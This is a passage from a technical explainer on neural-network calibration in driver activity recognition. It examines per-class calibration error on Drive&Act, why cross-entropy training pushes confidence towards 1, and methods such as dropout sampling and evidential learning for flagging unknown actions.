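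A milder version occurs in practice. Gupta and Ramdas tested a 50-layer image network on CIFAR-10. For predictions with confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, average confidence nearly matched accuracy overall, but accuracy was about 20% when the network predicted one class and 90% when it predicted another. Across four networks, calibration error calculated by predicted class was often two to three times the ordinary ECE. Roitberg and colleagues do not report this by-class error for I3D on the Drive&Act test clips, but it would be at least 15.97%, I3D's ordinary ECE, because it can never be lower than the ordinary error.

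This test has a blind spot of its own. A network that never predicts "opening backpack" makes no promise about that label, so there is nothing to check. Class-wise calibration fills the gap by testing the softmax value of each action on every clip, whether or not that action came top:

P(true action = a | softmax value of a = p) = p.

In the fetching example, if the network gives the remaining 0.05 to "opening backpack" in all 100 clips, the backpack score is correct, because five of the clips show that action. If it gives the 0.05 to "placing an object" instead, the backpack score is 0 when it should be 0.05. Ordinary ECE is the same in both cases because the top score is still 0.95.

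A class-wise average can hide the problem too. Suppose five of the 1,000 clips in a test set show someone opening a backpack, and the network gives that action a score of 0 on every clip. It misses all five, but its class-wise error for the action is only half a percentage point. Evaluators need to compare the error with how often the action occurs and report recall alongside it.

### A handful of clips per row

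The rows for rare activities are based on very few clips. A recall of 92.31% for closing the door from inside fits 12 clips out of 13, 81.82% for closing it from outside fits 9 out of 11, and 16.67% for putting a laptop away fits 1 out of 6. If the clips are independent, 12 out of 13 is compatible with a true recall anywhere from 64% to almost 100%, and 1 out of 6 with anything from below 1% to 64%. The real uncertainty is larger, because several clips may come from the same driver.

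The way the clips were prepared helps explain the small numbers. *Drive&Act* (Martin, Roitberg et al., 2019) divides each stretch of activity into pieces of three seconds or less. Reading a magazine can last for minutes and yield dozens of clips, while opening a door from inside often takes less than a second. The participants also followed instructions for twelve tasks per session. A "rare" action in Drive&Act is therefore one that is brief or that the tasks seldom required, and its rarity there may have little to do with how often drivers do it on the road.

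The same caution applies to the ECE column. When recall is zero, ECE equals mean confidence, so the 98.82% for opening a backpack adds no information to the two columns before it. For closing the door from outside, average confidence is 11.73 points above recall, but the ECE is 20.97% because the network is underconfident in some bins. With about 11 clips spread over several bins, much of that error could be due to chance.

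### How imbalance can distort confidence

There are theoretical reasons to expect trouble with rare classes, although the per-class table cannot establish how bad the calibration is. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (Lyu, Zhou and Zhong, 2025) analyses a linear classifier, which is also the last layer of I3D. In its model, each of two classes forms a bell-shaped cloud of points in a space with many features. The clouds overlap, so no boundary can classify every new example correctly. But with enough features relative to the number of training examples, some boundary will separate the training examples perfectly.

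I3D's last layer uses 1,024 features. Ten of the fifteen drivers would supply only about 30 training clips of opening a backpack and taking a laptop out of one. With far fewer clips than features, a boundary could almost certainly separate these two activities in training even if the features carried no information about the difference.

The distances of new examples from the classifier's boundary follow a bell curve, part of which lies on the wrong side. For training examples, the classifier in effect shifts that part to the correct side, up to a fixed safety margin. The average shift over all examples is limited, and rare examples add little to that average because there are few of them. The boundary therefore ends up closer to the rare class. In a simulation with 15% of examples in the rare class, more than half of that class's curve had been shifted to the margin. New rare examples are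 not shifted, and many fall on the wrong side.

The resulting error rates are Φ(−s − b) for the rare class and Φ(−s + b) for the common one. Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, s measures how well the classifier separates the classes, and b is the shift of the boundary, negative when the shift favours the common class. With s = 1 and b = −0.5, the classifier misses 31% of rare examples and 7% of common ones. Lyu and colleagues found the same distortion of training scores in features taken from images, film reviews and cell measurements.

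The theory supports the claim about calibration less directly. In simulations, calibration error rose as the classes became more unequal in size. Lyu and colleagues proved a corresponding result for mean squared error, which also depends on how informative the scores are, but not for calibration error. Both results concern a classifier whose boundary they had moved to equalise the two error rates, which makes it overestimate the probability of the rare class. If that class makes up 10% of examples, their formulas imply that examples given a score of 0.5 for it belong to it only 10% of the time. I3D, by contrast, overlooks rare actions. The theory also covers only two classes, and its extension to more is a conjecture supported by three-class experiments.

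*Class-Distribution-Aware Calibration for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition* (2021) reports that training on image datasets with a few large classes and many small ones makes predictions overconfident towards the common classes. If I3D behaves the same way, sorting its clips by predicted action would show some of the errors under labels such as "fetching an object", because those predictions would include the missed backpacks.

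### When the rare action is the dangerous one

Roitberg and colleagues note that uncommon events in a car are often linked to distraction. Drive&Act only partly supports this. In Martin and colleagues' frequency chart, talking on the phone and handling a phone are in the more common half of the activities. The less common half includes unfastening the seat belt and opening the door from inside, which are dangerous only when the car is moving.

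If the five backpack clips in the example instead showed a driver unfastening the belt at speed, the network would still report "fetching an object, 0.95" for all 100 clips, and that score would still be perfectly calibrated. No cut-off on it can separate the five dangerous clips from the other 95, because all 100 have the same score. A system that needs to catch them has to check the value for unfastening the belt and respond even when that value is low.

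Checking such low values takes a lot of data. If a network gives a dangerous action a value of 0.01 on each of 300 clips, about three of them should show the action if the network is calibrated, but there is still a 5% chance that none will. Researchers can stage the action many times to measure recall, but this makes it more common in the test set than on the road. Calibration measured on those clips would hold only for the staged mixture, unless the researchers reweighted the clips to match real driving.

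## Why does training drive the scores towards 1?

By the end of training, a network usually classifies almost all of its training clips correctly, so scores near 1 are justified on those clips. Training minimises cross-entropy, a loss that keeps falling as the score for the correct class gets closer to 1. On new clips the network makes mistakes, but its logits keep the large scale that suited the training clips, so many wrong answers get high scores too.

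### A push that never reaches zero

For a clip whose true action is y, the cross-entropy loss in terms of the logits z is

L = −z_y + ln Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Differentiating it gives

∂L/∂z_y = p_y − 1, and ∂L/∂zₖ = pₖ for every other action k,

where the p are the softmax values. Training adjusts the weights so that the logits move against these derivatives. In the earlier example, logits of 6 for eating, 3 for drinking and 1 for reading gave eating a score of 0.947. If the person is eating, the derivatives are −0.0535, 0.0471 and 0.0064, so the next step tends to raise the eating logit and lower the other two. The push weakens as the score rises, but no finite logits give a score of exactly 1, so it never stops.

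The simplest way to lower the loss on a correctly classified clip is to scale up all the logits together. Doubling them to (12, 6, 2) raises the score to 0.997 and cuts the loss from 0.055 to 0.003. If the person was actually drinking, the clip is misclassified and doubling raises the loss from 3.05 to 6.00. Across a set of eating and drinking clips that all have these logits, doubling lowers the average loss only if fewer than about 1.7% are misclassified. Training errors therefore limit how much the logits grow, and this limit disappears once the network classifies every training clip correctly.

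### Growth without end

In 2017, two groups described what happens next. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied linear classifiers on separable data, meaning that some setting of the weights classifies every training example correctly. From any starting point, moving the weights further in that separating direction lowers the loss on every example. No finite weights can therefore minimise the loss, and gradient descent makes them grow forever:

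w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

Here t is the number of training steps, ŵ is the direction that leaves the widest gap between the classes, and ρ(t) is a remainder that stays bounded for almost all datasets. The weights grow slowly because the gradient shrinks exponentially as the logits grow. Going from a thousand steps to a million roughly doubles the weights. Soudry and colleagues proved a matching result for softmax with several classes, and *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) found the same limiting direction for step sizes too large for the original proof.

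If the classifier's limiting direction gets even one validation example wrong, the validation loss must eventually rise, because the growing weights make that error ever more confident. Soudry and colleagues illustrated this with a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 without weight decay (a penalty on large weights):

| Epoch (pass through the training set) | 50 | 400 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
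| Size of the weights | 13.6 | 20.3 | 27.5 |
| Training error | 4% | 0.07% | 0% |
| Validation error | 12.4% | 9.1% | 8.9% |
| Validation loss | 0.52 | 0.77 | 1.18 |

The network made fewer mistakes on new images between the first and last columns, but its loss on them more than doubled. Soudry and colleagues advise engineers to ignore the rising loss and watch the error rate when deciding how long to train. This is good advice for a system that uses only the predicted category, but a system that also uses the confidence will end up with inflated scores.

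Guo and colleagues reported the same split for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100. At epoch 250 they cut the learning rate (the size of the training steps) to a tenth, and the test error and the negative log-likelihood both dropped immediately. The negative log-likelihood then rose for the rest of training, while the test error fell further, from 29% to 27%. They concluded that the network's gain in accuracy came with worse probabilities. Stopping when the negative log-likelihood was lowest would have given better scores but about two more errors per hundred images.

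The theorem covers linear classifiers. I3D's last layer is linear, but its input features also change during training, so the proof applies only if those features stabilize.

### Why the same loss is harmless on held-out clips

Corrections such as temperature scaling usually minimise the same cross-entropy loss as training, yet they lower the scores of overconfident networks. Roitberg and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to overfitting on labels that are always 0 or 1. To fit a correction, they freeze the network and use held-out clips, where the network makes a realistic number of mistakes.

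Suppose 100 held-out clips all have logits of 6 for eating, 3 for drinking and 1 for reading, and 80 show eating while 20 show drinking. If we multiply all the logits by the same factor, the loss is lowest when that factor is about 0.61, which gives eating a score of 0.83. This score differs slightly from 0.80 because the same factor must also fit the scores for drinking and reading. If all 100 clips showed eating, as they might in a training set that the network has fully learned, the loss would keep falling as the factor grew, and the score for eating would approach 1.

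Held-out clips protect against overconfidence only when few parameters are fitted to them. A large network trained on them for long enough would learn their labels too, and training would again push its scores towards 1. Temperature scaling fits only one parameter, which is too few to memorise the labels.

The best evidence that oversized logits are a real problem in video networks comes from rescaling them. Dividing I3D's logits by one fitted number lowered its negative log-likelihood on the Drive&Act test clips from 1.56 to 0.99 without changing any predictions, so over a third of its test loss came from the scale of the logits. For P3D, the loss fell from 2.12 to 1.63, or by about a quarter. These results do not show when the logits became larger than the evidence justified, or which features of the training caused this.

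### Size, batch normalisation and weight decay

Guo and colleagues varied several features of image networks to see which ones affected calibration. Adding layers, or adding filters to each layer, reduced the error rate but substantially increased the calibration error. They argue that a larger network can reach a lower training loss, and that once its answers are right, it can lower the loss further only by raising its confidence.

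Batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network to keep their distribution steady during training, also made calibration worse in a six-layer network, while slightly improving accuracy. This happened at both high and low learning rates. Guo and colleagues could not explain the effect.

Weight decay has a clearer mechanism, because it gives the loss a finite minimum. As a simplified two-class example, add a penalty of λ/2 times the squared gap between the two logits. On a correctly classified clip, training then stops where the push equals the pull of the penalty:

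1 − p = λ × gap

With λ = 0.01 this happens at a score of 0.966, and with λ = 0.001 at 0.995. Real weight decay acts on the weights instead of the logits, but it limits growth in a similar way.

In Guo and colleagues' 110-layer network, calibration kept improving as they added weight decay, well past the amount that gave the best accuracy. Engineers who choose the amount by accuracy alone will therefore tend to use too little for good calibration. Guo and colleagues noted that the best image networks of 2015 used a tenth as much weight decay as earlier ones, but said they could not claim that the network features they studied caused the miscalibration.

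### Overconfidence without memorisation

Memorisation of the training data cannot be the only cause of overconfidence, though Lane calls it the usual explanation. Bai, Mei and colleagues proved in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (2021) that logistic regression, the two-class counterpart of a linear softmax classifier, is overconfident even when it is exactly the right model and has far more training examples than features. In their analysis, confidence exceeds accuracy at every confidence level above 0.5, by an amount roughly proportional to d/n, the ratio of features to examples. They illustrated the effect in a simulation with 100 features and 2,000 examples.

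The cause is estimation error. Random variation in the training examples leaves the learned weights w slightly different from the true weights w*, in both length and direction. When the classifier reports confidence p, its actual accuracy is

E[σ((‖w*‖ / ‖w‖) cos θ · σ⁻¹(p) + ‖w*‖ sin θ · Z)]

where σ is the logistic function, θ is the angle between the two sets of weights, and Z is a standard normal variable. For instance, suppose the true weights have length 2 and the learned ones have the right length but point 18 degrees away. Predictions made at 90% confidence are then right about 88% of the time. If the learned weights are also 10% too long, the figure falls to about 85%.

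Some overconfidence can therefore remain even if training stops before the weights grow too large. Bai and colleagues add that penalising large weights generally reduces the error. They also constructed a classifier with a different output function that is underconfident over part of its range, so fitting a model to limited data does not by itself cause overconfidence.

I3D has 1,024 features and Drive&Act provides several thousand training clips, so the ratio of features to clips, d/n, is not negligible. But we can't use the theorem to calculate I3D's overconfidence, because the theorem assumes two classes and independent, normally distributed features.

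### Sharpness of the loss

A more recent account links calibration to the shape of the loss. The loss is sharp at a given setting of the weights if it curves steeply there, so that small changes in the weights can raise it a lot. In *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) tracked sharpness and ECE while training a small network with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10. They repeated this with five optimisers (the rules that turn derivatives into weight changes), using four learning rates for each.

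In a separate experiment, a 20-layer network was trained on the same images, once with ordinary cross-entropy and once with an added penalty for predictions that change when the pixels change slightly. The penalised version is called CalMO. The table gives the correlations from the small network and the test ECE from the 20-layer network.

| Optimiser | Correlation of sharpness with training ECE | Correlation of sharpness with test ECE | Test ECE, cross-entropy | Test ECE, CalMO |
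|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.83 | 0.96 | not tested | not tested |
| SGD | 0.84 | 0.97 | 8.1% | 5.6% |
| SAM | 0.92 | 0.98 | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| AdamW | 0.72 | 0.15 | 6.1% | 4.5% |
| Muon | 0.63 | −0.10 | 6.5% | 1.9% |

The two quantities rose and fell together on training images under every optimiser, but on test images they were nearly unrelated for AdamW and Muon. Muon brought the expected calibration error (ECE) close to zero on the training set, while the test ECE stayed high.

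Morosini and colleagues explain the link through the margin m, the lead of the true class's logit over its nearest rival. Let Q be the average of exp(−m) over the training set and K the number of classes. They prove that once every training example is right,

Q/K ≤ training ECE ≤ (K − 1)Q

and that sharpness has an upper limit proportional to Q, provided that changes in the weights have a bounded effect on the logits. As the logits grow, Q shrinks, and the training ECE has to shrink with it. But when accuracy is 100%, the only possible calibration error is underconfidence. A falling training ECE then simply means that the scores are approaching 1, which is the behaviour that causes trouble on new images.

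The bound is much weaker for test images because every misclassified image has a negative margin and contributes at least 1 to the average. With ten classes and a test error of 20%, Q is at least 0.2 and the upper limit on the ECE is at least 1.8, which is uninformative because ECE can never exceed 1.

Sharpness therefore looks more like another consequence of how the margins develop than a separate cause of overconfidence. The results for SAM, an optimiser designed to find flatter regions of the loss, are inconclusive. In the small network, training ECE changed in much the same way with SAM as with ordinary training. In the 20-layer network, SAM had the lowest test ECE with plain cross-entropy, but it also had the highest accuracy (85.0%, against 75.2% for SGD), which left less room for overconfidence.

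The gains from CalMO are more useful evidence because only the loss changed within each comparison. They show that changing the training objective can improve calibration, at least on small image tasks.

### What might make video worse

Roitberg and colleagues took their explanation of overfitting from research on images. They did not test it by varying the size, batch normalisation or weight decay of I3D or P3D. P3D is much deeper than I3D and had the larger calibration error, which fits the pattern for image networks. But P3D was also less accurate, whereas the deeper image networks were more accurate. I3D and P3D also differ in many other ways.

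Conditions in video training do favour overfitting. The driver study's I3D has about 12 million weights, and the published training procedure goes through the training clips 300 times. The rarest actions have only a dozen or so training clips each. *No Free Efficiency* (Liu, Sakuma and colleagues, 2026) describes image experiments in which networks were pre-trained on other data and then fine-tuned on a small set. They got every training image right, while test accuracy ranged from about 35% to 74%. With no training errors left, the cross-entropy loss itself would not have limited their logits. However, the overconfidence that the paper reports concerns language models.

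Video clips are also less independent than they seem. *EV9V*, a paper on heart-ultrasound video, notes that adjacent frames are highly correlated and usually show similar anatomy. The pieces that Drive&Act cuts from a long stretch of one driver reading a magazine probably look much alike too. During training, I3D takes a random run of 64 frames from each piece longer than that. Drive&Act's infrared videos run at 30 frames per second, so a three-second piece has 90 frames, and any two runs taken from it share at least 38 frames.

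If many clips are near-copies, the effective number of examples is smaller than the number of clips. In Bai and colleagues' formula, that would raise d/n and therefore the overconfidence. The formula assumes independent examples, so this is an inference. Testing it would require training one network on clips from a few drivers and another on the same number of clips from many drivers.

*C2F-TCN* (2022) labels every frame of a longer video with an action. Its calibration improved significantly when it combined predictions made at coarse and fine time scales and trained on features summarised over varying stretches of time. This suggests that training on more varied time spans improves calibration, but the evidence is partial because averaging several predictions can also make the scores less extreme.

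Researchers could test this directly on I3D with few resources. They could record its loss and accuracy on the validation drivers after every epoch, then repeat the training with more weight decay. If the explanation from image classifiers also holds for I3D, the validation loss should start to rise while accuracy is still improving, and more weight decay should delay or reduce the rise.

### Networks that are not overconfident

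Some later image networks are trained with softmax without becoming greatly overconfident. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* compared 180 image models from 16 families. Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixer, two families that do not rely on convolution, were among the best calibrated. Transformers use attention, which lets every part of an image influence every other part directly, while a convolutional filter covers only a small neighbourhood.

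BiT, a family of convolutional networks in the same comparison, was also well calibrated before any correction, so convolution alone does not explain the overconfidence. After temperature scaling, Vision Transformers were better calibrated than BiT models of equal accuracy.

Neither model size nor the amount of pre-training data explained the differences in calibration between model families. Larger models within a family tended to have slightly higher calibration error, but they were also more accurate. One BiT model had an ECE of 1.85% after temperature scaling whether it was pre-trained on 1.3 million or 300 million images. Longer pre-training made models more accurate but worse calibrated, which is consistent with logits that keep growing. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* suggests, partly as speculation, that architecture plays a major part.

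Some newer networks are underconfident instead. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, *Curved Representation Space of Vision Transformers* (2022) found two convolutional networks overconfident and two transformers underconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that current image models, including the convolutional network ConvNeXt, often lean towards underconfidence. It also found that their calibration error fell when the images became harder. That makes sense for an underconfident network, because its accuracy can fall towards its scores before dropping below them.

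Training methods may account for part of this. Label smoothing, for example, replaces the target of 1 for the true class with a lower value such as 0.9. The derivative for the correct logit becomes p − 0.9, which is zero when the score p reaches 0.9, so the logits stop growing there. Two published networks often differ in both training and architecture, so comparing them mixes the effects of the two.

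*EV9V* reports calibration figures for one transformer and one convolutional network on a benchmark of heart-ultrasound videos. Both networks were trained on 3,683 videos from 504 patients, covering nine standard views of the heart, and tested on 888 videos from 127 other patients.

| Network | Type | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | Fitted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniFormerV2 | video transformer | 94.41% | 96.6% | 3.21% | 1.20 |
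| TPN | 3D convolutional | 94.22% | 94.9% | 1.68% | 1.09 |
| STFM | convolutional and recurrent, evidence-based | 93.99% | 89.9% | 4.17% | 0.72 |

A temperature above 1 lowers the scores and one below 1 raises them. Of the two ordinary classifiers, the transformer, UniFormerV2, was more overconfident than TPN, so the advantage of transformers on images did not carry over here. *EV9V* gives a 95% interval of 92.53% to 95.60% for UniFormerV2's accuracy. The model's average confidence is above that range, so its overconfidence is probably real. TPN's average confidence is within its own accuracy interval, so its small excess could be due to chance.

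STFM, the network that *EV9V* proposes, was underconfident because it computes its scores differently. It estimates an amount of evidence for each of the nine views and adds 0.8 to each amount before dividing by the total. These additions lower the highest score. Even if all the evidence favours one view, that view needs about 57 units to score 0.90 and more than 630 to score 0.99. STFM also trains with a squared-error loss instead of cross-entropy.

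The two ordinary classifiers, UniFormerV2 with 114 million weights and TPN with 92 million, are much larger than the driver study's I3D, yet both were far less overconfident than I3D was on Drive&Act. Having many more weights than training videos is therefore not enough to produce a large calibration error. *EV9V* also trained a version of I3D, which classified 93.32% of the test videos correctly, but measured calibration only for STFM and the two most accurate alternatives.

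The average scores were probably similar in the two tasks, and most of the difference lay in accuracy, which was about 94% on heart ultrasound and 78% on Drive&Act. Scores fall on harder material, but accuracy can fall further, as it did with the face camera. So an ordinary classifier whose scores approach 1 in training can look well calibrated if it makes few errors on new clips, but become badly overconfident when the drivers, cameras or actions are harder.

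## What does the network report for an action it never learned?

An action-recognition network labels every clip as one of the actions it was trained on. When a driver does something else, the label must be wrong, but its score is often high. Known actions do tend to score higher than unknown ones. On driver footage, I3D gave a random known clip a higher score than a random unknown one about 81% of the time. The score can therefore help somewhat in detecting unknown actions, but a threshold chosen without examples of such actions can miss nearly all of them.

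### A list without "none of these"

Softmax divides a total probability of 1 among the known actions, leaving none for an unknown action. With 34 known actions, the highest value is at least 1/34, or about 2.9%, and equals that only when all the logits are equal. Because the network's prediction is always wrong for a clip of an unknown action, any confidence it reports for that clip is overconfidence.

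The softmax score depends only on the differences between logits, so it can be high even when no known action fits well. When a driver brushes their teeth, the hand moving to the mouth looks more like eating than reading. A network trained only on eating, drinking and reading might give those actions low logits of −4, −7 and −9 and still report eating with a confidence of about 0.95.

One repair is to add a class for unknown actions, but this requires training examples of them, and any set of examples covers only a few of the things people do. Berti, Pasquale and Natale (2026), in *A Baseline Study and Benchmark for Few-Shot Open-Set Action Recognition*, tried this with SAFSAR, a network that learns new actions from one or a few example videos. With one example per action, the extra class slightly improved the ranking on videos of diving. On UCF-101, a collection of 101 sports and everyday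 actions, it lowered the AUC from 94.55% to 75.15%. They suspect that the network memorised the scenes in the "unknown" training clips.

### Confidence far from the training data

If a network uses ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero, its confidence is certain to approach 1 on inputs that are extreme enough. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. Many networks use ReLU, including I3D and P3D.

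The proof starts from the fact that such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Inside each region, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Now take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, αx eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on, the logit of action k is

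α(vₖ · x) + aₖ

where vₖ and aₖ are fixed. The action with the largest vₖ · x takes the lead, and its lead grows in proportion to α. If there are two actions and the lead is 0.5α, the confidence is 0.73 at α = 2, 0.993 at α = 10 and 0.99995 at α = 20. The theorem needs only a mild condition, that no two actions have identical vₖ. Dividing the logits by a fixed temperature slows the growth but does not stop it.

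The theorem has limited implications for real video because a pixel cannot be brighter than white. Hein and colleagues scaled up the pixel values of random-noise images until the networks were 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor was 8.1 for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for one trained on photographs of house numbers, so most of the resulting inputs were not valid images. When they clipped the inputs back to the valid range, these two networks were still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of them. Networks can therefore be highly confident on valid but meaningless images, though the theorem does not guarantee it.

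An unknown action in a car is also not far from the training data in this sense. The cabin, the seat and often the clothing are familiar, and perhaps only the object in the driver's hand is new. Hein and colleagues' tests on real photographs are a better guide. They showed the CIFAR-10 network images from other collections:

| Images | Mean confidence | AUC, familiar against unfamiliar | Share accepted at a cut-off that accepts 95% of familiar images |
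|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 94.9% | – | 95% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 85.0% | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 85.6% | 71.5% |
| ImageNet subset | 75.7% | 85.8% | 69.8% |
| Classrooms | 73.8% | 87.2% | 66.7% |

Even with an AUC of 85%, a cut-off that keeps nearly all the familiar images also lets through at least two-thirds of the unfamiliar ones.

Hein and colleagues then trained the network to spread its scores evenly on noise images, including noise altered to provoke high confidence. Its confidence on ordinary noise fell from 82.5% to 10%, the lowest possible value with ten classes. But it stayed at 76.4% on CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble the known classes. Most unknown actions in a car will also resemble known ones.

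### Familiar scenes, unfamiliar actions

Video networks often recognise an action partly by where it takes place. *Evidential Deep Learning for Open Set Action Recognition* trained networks on UCF-101 and tested them on HMDB-51 clips as unknown actions. Of these, the network most often mistook "shoot ball" for a known action, usually "archery". The paper attributes this to the large areas of grass in both.

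The paper measured how much a network called TSM depends on the setting by training it on ten actions from Kinetics, including surfing, playing the piano and driving a golf ball, then testing it on Mimetics, which shows the same actions out of context, such as surfing indoors. Accuracy fell from 91.18% on Kinetics to 26.56% on Mimetics, where guessing would give about 10%. An added training step that discourages reliance on static appearance raised accuracy on Mimetics to 34.38%. All the published Mimetics percentages correspond to whole numbers of clips out of 128, so the network probably classified ten more clips correctly.

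In *SOAR*, Zhai, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured how scene familiarity affects the detection of unknown actions. They used a separate scene classifier to calculate how far each test video's setting was from that of the most similar training video. They then divided the unknown clips into 20 groups by this distance and used AUC to measure how well several methods separated each group from the known clips. Separation was worse for unknown clips in more familiar scenes. When they grouped the known clips instead, separation was worse for those in unfamiliar scenes. For every method, the correlation between scene distance and AUC was stronger than 0.7.

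By this measure, unknown actions are hard to spot in a car, because every clip shows the same familiar scene. That scene also doesn't help the network tell known activities apart, so the network probably relies on objects instead. A network that has learned to link a white rectangle with reading a magazine may well report "reading" when a driver unfolds a map.

### Known and unknown activities in the same car

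Roitberg, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Open Set Driver Activity Recognition*, built a test for this situation from Drive&Act. They trained on 24 of the 34 activities and held out the other ten as unknowns, five for validation and five for testing. They repeated this with ten random choices of activities. The known and unknown clips come from the same cabin and camera, so a method cannot do well merely by detecting that the unknown clips come from a different collection, as it could in tests that mix UCF-101 with HMDB-51.

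However, the test may be too easy, because the same drivers could appear in both the training and test clips. The paper splits the clips of known activities into 60% for training and 20% each for validation and testing, but it does not mention keeping each driver's clips in a single set. Any overlap would make the known test clips more similar to the training clips than clips of a new driver would be.

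Roitberg and colleagues compared I3D's plain softmax confidence with two older techniques that use the network's internal features instead of its scores. A one-class support vector machine (SVM) learns a boundary around the features of the known clips and flags whatever falls outside it. A Gaussian mixture model represents those features as a mix of 24 bell-shaped distributions and flags clips that are unlikely under that model. Both did much worse than plain confidence, with AUCs of 59.35% for the SVM and 65.73% for the mixture model, against 81.05%.

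### Repeated predictions with dropout

Roitberg and colleagues also tried to measure how uncertain the network's weights are. An ordinary network has one fixed value for each weight, although many other values would have fitted the training clips about as well. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over the weights, which starts as a prior and is updated with the training data. Its prediction is an average over all the plausible weights. Nobody can compute this average exactly for large networks, so researchers approximate it.

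Dropout offers a cheap approximation. During training, it sets a random selection of values inside the network to zero at each step, which reduces overfitting. Engineers normally switch it off afterwards. In dropout sampling they leave it on, so that the same clip gives slightly different scores each time. Roitberg and colleagues applied it just before I3D's last layer, T times per clip, and averaged the results:

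mean score = (1/T) Σₜ softmax(W Dₜ x + b)

Here x holds the clip's features, W and b are the weights and constants of the last layer, and Dₜ is the random pattern of zeros in round t. Suppose three rounds give eating scores of 0.98, 0.60 and 0.82. The mean is 0.80 and the variance is 0.036. Another clip with scores of 0.79, 0.80 and 0.81 has the same mean but a variance of only 0.0001, so its prediction depends less on particular weights. In this design the features x do not change between rounds, so if an unknown action has almost the same features as eating, every round will predict eating.

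Roitberg and colleagues' best method, selective voting, combines the variances of several outputs. For each known activity, it selects the outputs whose variance stays nearly the same across training clips of that activity. When the network labels a new clip "eating", the method averages the variances of the outputs selected for eating and treats a high average as a sign of an unknown activity.

| Method | Test AUC | Spread over ten splits |
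|---|---|---|
| One-class SVM | 59.35% | 11.19 |
| Gaussian mixture model | 65.73% | 7.09 |
| Plain I3D confidence | 81.05% | 4.64 |
| Dropout, variance of top score, 10 rounds | 82.28% | 4.48 |
| Dropout, mean of top score, 10 rounds | 82.88% | 3.94 |
| Dropout, mean of top score, 100 rounds | 83.60% | 3.93 |
| Dropout with selective voting | 84.33% | 3.85 |

Selective voting beat plain confidence by 3.28 points, which is less than the spread between splits. The gain could still be real, because all the methods used the same ten splits, and some choices of unknown activities are harder for every method. The differences on each split would show whether it is, but the paper gives only averages.

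The gain was larger when the system also had to name the known activities. With "unknown" as a 25th possible answer, selective voting raised accuracy averaged over classes from 44.02% to 57.55%, and accuracy per clip from 74.83% to 77.62%. According to Roitberg and colleagues, I3D would usually have misclassified the known clips that voting rejected by mistake.

### Counting evidence

Evidential learning tries to get a measure of uncertainty from a single pass through the network. The network produces an amount of evidence eₖ for each of the K known actions, which can be zero or more but never negative. In the version that *Evidential Deep Learning for Open Set Action Recognition* uses, eₖ is the exponential of the logit. The remaining steps are short:

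αₖ = eₖ + 1, S = Σₖ αₖ, pₖ = αₖ / S, u = K / S

The α values define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible lists of probabilities. When S is large, the distribution concentrates around the list of pₖ. When there is no evidence, every αₖ is 1, all lists are equally likely, and the uncertainty u is 1. The next table applies these formulas to three sets of logits for eating, drinking and reading.

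| Logits | Softmax confidence | Evidential confidence | Uncertainty u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.947 | 0.942 | 0.007 |
| −4, −7, −9 | 0.947 | 0.337 | 0.994 |
| 6, 6, 1 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.004 |

Softmax gives the same scores for the first two rows, but the added 1s make the evidential scores depend on the absolute size of the logits. In the last row, strong evidence for two actions gives low confidence but also low uncertainty, so the method can distinguish a near tie between actions from a lack of evidence.

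This helps only if unknown actions produce little evidence, which the basic training loss does not ensure. For a clip whose true action is y, the loss is −ln(α_y / S), which keeps falling as the evidence for y grows, much like ordinary cross-entropy. Every training clip also shows a known action. The paper therefore adds a penalty for low uncertainty on wrong predictions and high uncertainty on right ones. It also adds the training step that helped on Mimetics by reducing reliance on static appearance.

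The complete method, DEAR, had the highest AUC on all four networks in the paper when HMDB-51 supplied the unknown actions. The "Bayesian" column shows results for networks that learn a distribution over their weights directly instead of using dropout.

| Network | Plain softmax | Dropout | Bayesian | Evidential (DEAR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 75.68% | 75.07% | 74.66% | 77.08% |
| TSM | 77.99% | 73.85% | 73.42% | 78.65% |
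| TPN | 77.97% | 74.13% | 72.68% | 79.23% |
| SlowFast | 79.16% | 75.41% | 74.78% | 82.94% |

The improvement probably did not come from the evidential scores. On TPN, evidential learning without the two additions had an AUC of 77.12%, slightly below plain softmax. The penalty raised this to 77.49%, and the step against static appearance raised it to 79.23%. The paper did not test that step with an ordinary softmax, which might have improved just as much.

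The figures for all the methods are probably somewhat too low because the paper did not remove actions that occur in both collections, such as golf. A network that correctly recognised golf in HMDB-51 was therefore penalised for it. If five of the 51 "unknown" actions were actually known and their clips scored like other known clips, I3D's 75.68% would correspond to about 78.5% on the remaining 46.

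### Why dropout helped in one study and not in the other

On driver footage, dropout sampling improved on plain confidence by one to three points. In the DEAR paper, it did worse than plain confidence on all four networks, by 0.6 points on I3D and about four on the others. The number of sampling rounds is unlikely to explain the difference, because the DEAR paper used ten, which was enough for most of the gain on driver footage.

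A more likely reason is that the studies used the results of the rounds differently. The DEAR paper used BALD, which is the entropy of the averaged scores minus the average entropy of the individual rounds. Entropy is high when scores are spread evenly over the actions, and the subtraction leaves only the disagreement between rounds. If every round gives eating 0.5 and drinking 0.5, BALD is zero and the clip looks familiar. The driver study used the mean score, so the low confidence of 0.5 would still serve as a warning.

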